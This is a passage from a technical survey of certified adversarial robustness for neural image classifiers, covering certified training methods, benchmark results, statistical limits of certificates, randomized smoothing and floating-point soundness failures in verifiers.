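| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent | Certified upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the bound | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

After training on the bound, the true error under the worst perturbation lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, which leaves only 171 of the 10,000 test images unresolved. The only comparable guarantee at the time, by Raghunathan and colleagues, was an upper limit of 35% on this error, and their method handled only two-layer networks.

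The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Wong and Kolter used the same architecture and radius on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The error without an attack rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the certified limit was 34.53%. On smartphone sensor data labelled with the wearer's activity, the error without an attack rose from 4.95% to 7.80% at ε = 0.05. The certified limit was 21.90%, barely above the 21.52% error under attack.

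Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card and required between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the method infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

### Training with interval bounds

IBP takes far less computation, but its bounds are extremely loose on a deep network with random initial weights, and minimising them from the start makes training unstable.

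Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced the bound gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the procedure. Over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data, ε rises to its final value while the algorithm minimises

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule in 2021. They chose the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and added a penalty that stabilises the first epochs.

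Melis and colleagues list a well-tuned IBP result for MNIST at ε = 0.1, with 98.87% ordinary accuracy and 98.26% certified accuracy. Its certified error is 1.74%, compared with Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. Part of the improvement must come from the larger network, better tuning and a stronger program for the final check, but the result is still striking for such a crude bound.

### Why looser bounds often train better

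According to Melis and colleagues, training on tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results in practice than training on IBP. One would expect the opposite, because a tighter bound should interfere less with what the network learns. In the example, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − t at (0, 0), so t only has to fall below 0.5, and the network can keep more of its dependence on x₂.

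Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss, which gradient descent relies on. Some tight relaxations lack it. For example, suppose a margin is c + max(a, 0), where a ranges from −1 to u. CROWN's lower line is commonly given slope 0 when u is below 1 and slope 1 when u is above 1. If a training step moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the margin drops from c to c − 1, and the gradient before the step does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower bound is c both before and after the step.

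The other property is sensitivity, which is how much a bound changes when the weights change. In a method such as CROWN, changing an early weight shifts the ranges of many later neurons, which changes the slopes of their lines. The backward pass then multiplies these slopes together across layers. A loss that depends on the weights in such a complicated way is hard to minimise, even if its value is closer to the true worst loss.

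Mao, Müller and colleagues also report that IBP training makes the resulting network's interval bounds tight. They did not find this effect with methods that train without IBP. The looseness of IBP on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its looseness on a network trained with it. The same happens in the example, where the box is far too large at t = 1 and exact at t = 0.

If optimisation is the obstacle to training with tight bounds, smoothing the loss should make them usable. Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise does make them usable, which supports the explanation based on continuity.

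A moderately tighter bound can evidently help, however, when the region is small. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden bounds with IBP and the final bound with CROWN, and usually shifts back towards pure IBP as training proceeds. Kaulen and colleagues tuned this shift on CIFAR-10. The best settings ended with almost no weight on CROWN's bound at radius 8/255 but kept much more at 2/255, where the resulting networks had about four percentage points more certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP alone.

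### Mixing attacks with bounds

The true worst loss over a region lies between the loss at the worst input an attack finds and the loss from IBP. Training on the attack alone gives networks that nobody can certify, and training on IBP alone sacrifices too much accuracy. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ) · attack loss + λ · IBP loss.

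With λ = 0 this is training on attacks, and with λ = 1 it is IBP training. At (0, 0) in the example, only the IBP term depends on t, so λ determines how strongly that point pushes t towards zero. A smaller λ makes it easier for another training point, such as (0, 3), to keep t large.

When λ is below 1, the weighted loss may be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value does not prove that the worst loss is low. The certificates are still sound because a separate program computes them after training. That program can also use much tighter bounds than IBP. Branch and bound certified (0, 0) at t = 1, where IBP fails badly, so training only has to make the network simple enough for branch and bound to finish in time, which does not require reducing t all the way to 0.25.

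The best weights can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied λ between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a related loss on TinyImageNet. As they reduced λ, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both increased. Certified accuracy also increased at first, then fell steeply once the IBP term became too weak.

SABR, by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023), reduces the influence of IBP in a different way. It runs an attack and applies IBP to a small box near the input that the attack finds, instead of to the whole region. Suppose the attack on the example finds (1, 0) and the box has radius 0.1. The box is centred at (0.9, 0) so that it stays inside the region. IBP's lower bound over the box is 0.5 − 0.2t, compared with 0.5 − 2t over the full region, so t has a tenth of its former effect on the bound. SABR becomes training on attacks as the box shrinks to a point, and IBP training as the box grows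 to fill the region.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, uses six seven-layer networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking each network with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
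|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but might be more robust. If the wide network is robust on every image for which verification timed out, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. Determining which is more robust would require faster verification.

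At 8/255, faster verification could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points, the share of test images on which verification timed out. The standard network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, and subtracting the certified images and the timeouts leaves about 20% of the test set. The network classifies these originals correctly but misclassifies at least one point in the region around each, so a larger gain would require a different network.

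In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time. The organisers used 60 of the checks for the competition, ten from each network, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck decided 33, and no other program decided more than 20. SuperSimple, the baseline that uses linear bounds without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Ladner and colleagues warn that better training has limited practical value if verifying the resulting networks takes too long.

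### Learning from a network trained on attacks

Two papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns partly by imitating an existing one (the teacher). Each teacher has the same architecture as its student and was trained on attacks. Networks trained this way are more accurate than certifiable ones.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the outputs of the teacher's last hidden layer. Ideally, training would penalise the largest difference between the student's outputs anywhere in the region and the teacher's outputs at the unperturbed input. Computing that maximum is as impractical as computing the worst loss, so De Palma again combines an attack with IBP bounds. Across six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy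 from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose by 2.55 percentage points and certified accuracy by 1.16. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. It keeps the IBP term of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. The usual loss rewards a larger margin however large it already is, whereas imitating a teacher gives the margin a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Their networks reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at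 8/255.

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same software, teacher and settings at 2/255. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the images and CC-Dist 59.80%, although CC-Dist had higher ordinary accuracy, at 81.04% against 79.21%. This is weak evidence that imitating probabilities is the better approach, because the shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified 64.60% in De Palma's own setup. Melis and colleagues concede that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

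### How tuning distorts the comparison

Every certified training method has many settings, such as the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and the weight on the bound. Changing them usually trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. If a paper reports one network per method, the differences in its results may therefore reflect the chosen trade-off or the time spent tuning rather than the methods themselves.

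Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. The table compares earlier published results on CIFAR-10 with points they selected from these fronts. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

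| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |

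At 2/255, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, remain clearly ahead after retuning. At 8/255, all four methods certify between 33.77% and 35.09% of the images, and IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the retuned networks in the table. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The older methods had looked worse partly because later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound.

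These figures are probably higher than the methods would achieve on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings using a fifth of the training images instead, every method's front at 2/255 was worse.

Kaulen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that researchers spend too much time on verification. Checking the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and gave the same final front. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify, since longer limits add few certificates.

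### Method, network or task

Certified training might reduce accuracy because the training method is poor, because the network cannot represent an accurate function that is also easy to bound, or because robustness and accuracy conflict in the task itself. Comparing teachers with students helps separate these causes, since they have the same architecture. The table uses the networks from Melis and colleagues.

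| Data and radius | Ordinary accuracy, trained on attacks | Ordinary accuracy, AD-CERT | Under AutoAttack, trained on attacks | Under AutoAttack, AD-CERT | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
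| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Making a network certifiable loses almost no accuracy on MNIST, and at ε = 0.3 the AD-CERT network is more accurate under attack than its teacher. The loss is large on CIFAR-10, where larger networks trained on attacks can be more accurate than these teachers, so the gap to the best empirical results is probably larger than the table shows.

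This loss does not seem inherent to the task. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes imply that an accurate and robust classifier exists for those images at both radii, though not that it can be learned from limited data. Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the ordinary accuracy of the networks trained on attacks by about 15 percentage points, even though their training uses no bounds. Requiring a network that a program can certify lowers it by another 20 points at 8/255. Some of that second loss might come with real robustness that AutoAttack cannot measure, because nobody has proved that the teachers resist every attack. But the students also do worse under AutoAttack, so the results show no sign of this.

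Part of the lost accuracy is due to the training method, since distillation and better tuning have both raised accuracy without changing the architecture. However, these gains are small compared with the gap, especially at 8/255.

The kind of network also matters. SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, does not use ReLUs and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. Melis and colleagues list its results at 8/255 as 54.84% ordinary accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, the latter about 4.5 percentage points higher than for the best ReLU network in their comparison. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. Making them wider has not helped, as the competition's networks show. But SortNet certifies only 56.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 18.18% of TinyImageNet images at 1/255, far below the best ReLU networks.

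## What a certificate says about training, test and future inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of test images. Someone who plans to use the network cares more about future inputs, and a certificate for one input proves nothing about most others.

### One network, one point, one region

A certificate for a network f, a data point x with label y, and a region B(x) proves that

for every x′ in B(x), f(x′) = y.

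Only x′ varies in this statement. If an engineer later fine-tunes the network or rounds its weights to save memory, f becomes a different function and the old certificates no longer apply.

No classifier that predicts more than one class can have a certificate at every possible input. If an image that the network labels "3" is faded into one that it labels "8" in steps smaller than ε, the predicted class must change at some step. The images just before and after the change are within ε of each other but get different predictions, so neither can have a certificate. A designer can only hope that such images are rare in practice.

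Certified training may produce certificates for nearly all the training images, but these cover only the regions around those images. A new image usually lies outside all of these regions. Moving the edge of a pen stroke by one pixel can change a pixel's value by almost 1, far more than the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, so two people's handwritten 3s almost never fall in the same region.

Collecting more training images closes this gap very slowly. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites estimates that MNIST images vary in about 13 independent ways and CIFAR-10 images in about 26. Halving the typical distance from a new image to its nearest training image would then take roughly 8,000 (2¹³) times as many images for MNIST and 67 million (2²⁶) times as many for CIFAR-10.

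If a new image lies inside a certified training region and has the same label as the training image, the network classifies it correctly, but a perturbation may move it out of the region, where the certificate no longer applies. If the new image is a distance s from the training image, the training region needs a radius of ε + s to contain the new image's whole ball of radius ε. The same paper proves a statistical version of this. Robustness at ε on test data typically requires training at a larger radius, though too large a radius can reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

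### Certified accuracy as an estimate

A network can still do well on new inputs that lie in no training region, and researchers measure this by certifying test images that played no part in training. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. Each of the 6,604 certificates is a proof, but the share itself is an estimate from a sample. For a share p of n images, the usual 95% interval is

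p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6604 and n = 10,000, the interval is plus or minus 0.93 percentage points, or 65.11% to 66.97%. It widens to plus or minus 4.2 points for 500 images and 9.3 points for 100.

This interval accounts only for the random selection of test images. It assumes that new inputs come from the same source as those images, so it doesn't apply to photographs from a different camera or in thick fog. It also assumes that nobody chose the network for its results on these images. The images on which the verifier ran out of time add a separate uncertainty that a larger test set would not remove.

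The 66% figure is the chance that a randomly drawn image is both correctly classified and certified, so the first assumption fails when an attacker can choose which image to alter. For example, a spammer who needs to get only one message past a filter can try many, and is most likely to succeed with those that have no certificate.

Retraining the same network can also change the result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. They tried to certify 100 test images per network at ε = 0.007. The share certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points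 and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

Le and Cao note that this standard deviation is larger than the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which are at most 9.85 points and come without confidence intervals. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their networks had ordinary training and they tested radii at which the verifier could certify some images but not others, where small differences between networks matter most. Networks trained to be certifiable may vary much less. But Le and Cao are right to criticize the missing intervals. De Palma also had to compare his gains with earlier gains that each came from a single seed.

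Le and Cao tested whether a network chosen for having the most certificates would keep its advantage on other images. They split their 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the certificate counts in the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 across the ten networks. On photographs of Mars's surface, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31 at one radius. This is weak evidence that the advantage disappears, because the Mars networks differed by only about six points at that radius, too little for 50 images to measure reliably.

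### Why robustness can generalise worse than accuracy

A network can be robust on nearly all its training images but on a much smaller share of test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a large CIFAR-10 network on adversarially perturbed images. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so most of the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was specific to robustness. The gap was small on MNIST.

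To explain this, they studied a problem with two classes whose points scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ. Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and each input has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses a single example from the first class as the weights w of a linear classifier. On a new example from that class, the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier makes fewer than one error in 10,000. The noise in the weights hardly matters because it mostly cancels in the sum over the inputs.

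The noise in the weights does not cancel for an attacker, who can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and so benefits from every noisy weight. Here ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker can remove about 10,200 from the margin and cause errors on roughly half the examples. Averaging four examples halves the noise, which leaves a typical margin of 4,600 under attack and an error rate below one in 1,000. A robust classifier does exist, since using θ itself as the weights leaves a margin of 7,500, but one example is not enough to find it.

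Schmidt and colleagues study data whose noise grows with the number of inputs, d, so that one example is still just enough for ordinary accuracy. They prove that the number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly as ε²√d, and that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of log d. Below that limit, any algorithm's expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

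The result depends heavily on the data, and real photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions. In a second problem, every input value is 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robustness requires no extra examples. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which helps explain why robustness is much easier to learn on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

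Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied the problem without assuming a particular distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples. For losses between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average loss ≤ training loss + 2B × complexity + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

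The same inequality holds for the worst loss over each region if the complexity of the worst-case losses replaces that of the ordinary losses. Yin and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the worst-case complexity is never smaller than the ordinary complexity. If training limits only the Euclidean length of w, the worst-case complexity must grow with the input dimension d, because ‖w‖₁ can be √d times the Euclidean length. Limiting ‖w‖₁ instead removes this growth. In their experiments, penalising ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap between robust training and test error.

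For deep networks, this theory has been much less informative. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds as too loose to be useful in many settings. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that some of them bound an easier substitute for the worst-case loss and so do not limit the robust gap itself. The second paper also reports that by 2021, the best methods for training networks on attacks had reduced this gap to about 20 percentage points, with roughly 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing.

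Some of the extra examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Measuring instability does not require labels. Training with unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

However, more data can increase the difference in ordinary test error between robust and standard classifiers. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for simple distributions. Longer training can also hurt. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust overfitting, in which the loss under attack keeps falling on training images while robust accuracy on test images gets worse.

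Most of these experiments used networks trained on attacks, and the size of the gap may differ for certified training. Certifying a finished network on fresh test images measures its robustness on new data directly, without needing to know the gap.

### Checking inputs at run time

A test-set certificate requires a label. In use, the network receives an input z that may already be an attacker's altered version of some original x, and nobody has labelled either. Wong and Kolter show that a verifier can instead take the class that the network predicts for z and try to prove that every input within ε of z gets the same class.

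Suppose a certificate shows that the network gives the same class to every input within ε of z. If an attacker made z by changing x by at most ε, then x is one of those inputs, so the attack did not change the network's answer. A system that flags every input without such a certificate therefore catches every attack that stays within ε and turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The argument relies on symmetry, meaning that x must lie in the region around z whenever z lies in the region around x. Norm balls have this property, but the boxes around a sentence's generated variants generally do not, so a certificate for the box around the received sentence may not cover the original.

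Even with a norm ball, the check does not establish whether the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and predicts class A if it is positive and B if it is negative. With ε = 0.1, the verifier certifies every input more than 0.1 from zero. The correct class in every row below is A.

| Original input | Input received | Prediction | Certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
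| 0.3 | 0.3 (unchanged) | A | Yes | Right answer accepted |
| 0.05 | 0.05 (unchanged) | A | No | Harmless input flagged |
| 0.05 | −0.05 (moved by 0.1) | B | No | Attack flagged |
| 0.05 | −0.15 (moved by 0.2) | B | Yes | Wrong answer accepted |
| −0.3 | −0.3 (unchanged) | B | Yes | Wrong answer accepted |

In the fourth row, the attacker used a larger change than the check allows for and moved the input well inside the wrong class. In the last row, there was no attack, and the classifier got an unusual member of class A wrong. An input that belongs to no class, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier, can also receive a certificate.

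An attacker can also use the check to stop the system from accepting a right answer, though not to get a wrong one accepted. For example, an original at 0.15 has a certificate, but the verifier flags the input if the attacker moves it to 0.05. To rule this out, the prediction must stay the same within 2ε of the original, because the attacker moves the input by up to ε and the verifier then checks another ε around it.

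Flagging harmless inputs is a drawback even without an attacker. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network classifies 98.20% of unaltered test images correctly and has a certificate for 94.18%, so the system would flag 4.02% of the images despite classifying them correctly. For the standard-width CIFAR-10 network, the figure is 17.5% at 2/255 and 21.7% at 8/255. Some of these images have a counterexample nearby, while for others the verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too loose.

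The time limit matters more here than in a laboratory. A bank might be able to wait several minutes before accepting an unusual cheque, but a car cannot wait that long to identify a road sign. A system that must respond quickly can use only the faster bounds, which certify fewer inputs.

### Points that are neither certified nor attacked

When a verifier cannot certify a test point and no attack succeeds on it, the network's robustness at that point is unknown. For Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, these points make up 3.31% of the test images, the difference between the network's accuracy under AutoAttack (68.39%) and its certified accuracy (65.08%).

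The undecided share is much larger for its teacher, the network trained on attacks. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.41%, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so Melis and colleagues list the teacher's certified accuracy as about zero. Ten images are a very small sample. Even if α,β-CROWN could certify 26% of all images in that time, it would certify none out of ten about one time in twenty. Whatever the exact rate, the results do not establish whether the teacher is more robust than the student.

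Most undecided points may well be robust. In Salman and colleagues' experiments on small MNIST networks, the exact solver proved that many of the images left undecided by the best linear program were robust: at least 79% for ordinary training (ε = 0.02) and at least 59% for training on attacks (ε = 0.1). These rates may not hold for larger networks, and they don't identify which undecided images are robust. For anyone who needs a guarantee, each undecided image therefore still counts as unprotected. Comparing two training methods requires both the certified and the empirical figure.

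### Guarantees against random changes

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) argue in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* that a random model of the input is often more realistic than a worst-case one when an application has noise but no attacker. They draw random inputs, run the network on each, and fit a set around the outputs. With enough samples, the set contains, with high confidence, the outputs for all but a small fraction of random inputs. If every output in the set is safe, the network is safe for all but that fraction.

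This method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size and design. A simpler calculation gives an idea of its strength. If 3,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such perturbations would. But an attacker needs only one perturbation that causes an error.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but it gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. It replaces the base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input and returns the class that f would choose most often. The standard reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

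Suppose f chooses class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9, this is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with p. An attacker who moves x by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise cloud by r. The share of noisy copies in class A falls fastest if a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates A from everything else. If that boundary is a distance t from x, then p = Φ(t/σ), and the share after the move is Φ((t − r)/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r < t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least this share in A after the same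 move, so the certificate does not depend on f's internals.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a statistical lower bound on p in the formula. Suppose 90% of the copies fall in class A, σ is 0.5, and the required confidence is 99.9%. The certified radius is then about 0.56 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000, close to the 0.64 that the formula gives for p = 0.9. Each certificate has up to one chance in 1,000 of relying on an overestimate of p, so about ten in 10,000 certificates might do so. The verifiers in earlier sections don't have this statistical risk.

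The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies fall in the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the limit is about 2.5σ. Raising σ extends the limit, but stronger noise hides more of the image and makes f less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to ease this tradeoff by letting the noise level vary between inputs.

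Sampling takes a lot of computation when the system is in use. An ordinary classifier runs once per image, while certifying a prediction with 100,000 copies takes 100,000 runs. Returning an answer without a certificate takes fewer copies, but still many more than one. If the system runs the base classifier just once on the image as received, the certificate doesn't apply, because it only covers g.

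The natural region for Gaussian noise is an ℓ2 ball, which makes comparison with the earlier results difficult. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least 0.43. With σ = 0.5, the classifier must then assign 81% of the noisy copies to the correct class. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius must be at least 1.74, and the classifier must assign 99.97% of the copies correctly.

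The main advantage of smoothing is that f can be a classifier of any size, as long as it classifies noisy inputs well. Researchers used to achieve this by training f on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that they can now put a denoiser in front of a classifier trained in the ordinary way, such as a diffusion model, which is an image generator that learns to remove noise. The certificate stays valid because the formula treats the denoiser and classifier together as f.

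*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this approach to ImageNet, using a diffusion model for 256×256 images and BEiT-large, a pre-trained classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy. Each image has 196,608 colour values, 64 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The noise is strong, with σ between 1 and 2, while pixel values span a range of only 1 or 2. Because certification takes so much computation, the tests use 250 images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a sampling interval of plus or minus 6 points.

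These ℓ2 radii guarantee much smaller ℓ∞ radii on images. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.28. On a 256×256 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside that region has a radius of 0.7/255, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 1/255 could leave the certified region.

Recent work has also reduced the computation that certification needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results from two small computers, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. With uniform instead of Gaussian noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.8% on the Jetson at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at a radius of 3. These percentages are not comparable with the 66.04% from the competition because the regions are different. Within an ℓ1 radius of 3, an attacker can change three of the image's 3,072 colour values completely,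 or all of them by 0.25/255.

Smoothing is no longer the only method for very large classifiers. Le and Cao's survey includes a 2026 paper by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson that certifies networks with up to billions of parameters using Lipschitz bounds, without random sampling.

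## Rounding errors and software faults in certification

The certificates described so far are theorems about networks that compute with real numbers. But the deployed program and the verifier that issues the certificate both round their numbers, and either may contain bugs. A certificate can therefore be false, or it can hold for the mathematical network but not for the deployed software.

### How rounding changes a sum

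Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits: about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. Just above 2⁵³, double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The order of addition then matters. Working from left to right,

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 2, but 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0.

A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of terms in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size. On parallel hardware, the order may also change from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the real-number output, while a practically sound one correctly bounds every output that the deployed program might give.

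Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by outward rounding, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact sum, but it may not contain the sum the deployed program computes. In the first order above, every intermediate result is exact, so the interval contains only 2 and misses the possible output 0. In the second order, outward rounding gives an interval from 0 to 4, which contains both.

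Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding covers the deployed program's result if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and with the same precision. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding an order that produces it is NP-hard.

### Counterexamples to certified predictions

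Rounding errors in a trained network's scores are usually tiny, so they matter only where the smallest margin is also tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can find such places. They trained small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified them with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' program based on the mixed-integer encoding. For each dataset, they took 32 certified test images and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used MIPVerify to find a point in the region with almost the lowest margin. Keeping the point inside the region, they changed small patches of it at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept the changes that lowered the margin.

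Repeating the attack on five implementations of the networks' convolutional layers gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, the attack found an input that the deployed program misclassified, although MIPVerify had certified the whole region. The Winograd algorithm, which trades numerical accuracy for speed, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These results prove that certificates from a standard verifier can be false, but they do not show how often this happens on ordinary images, because the attack moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify. Looser bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds are too loose to certify a point with almost no margin.

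### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

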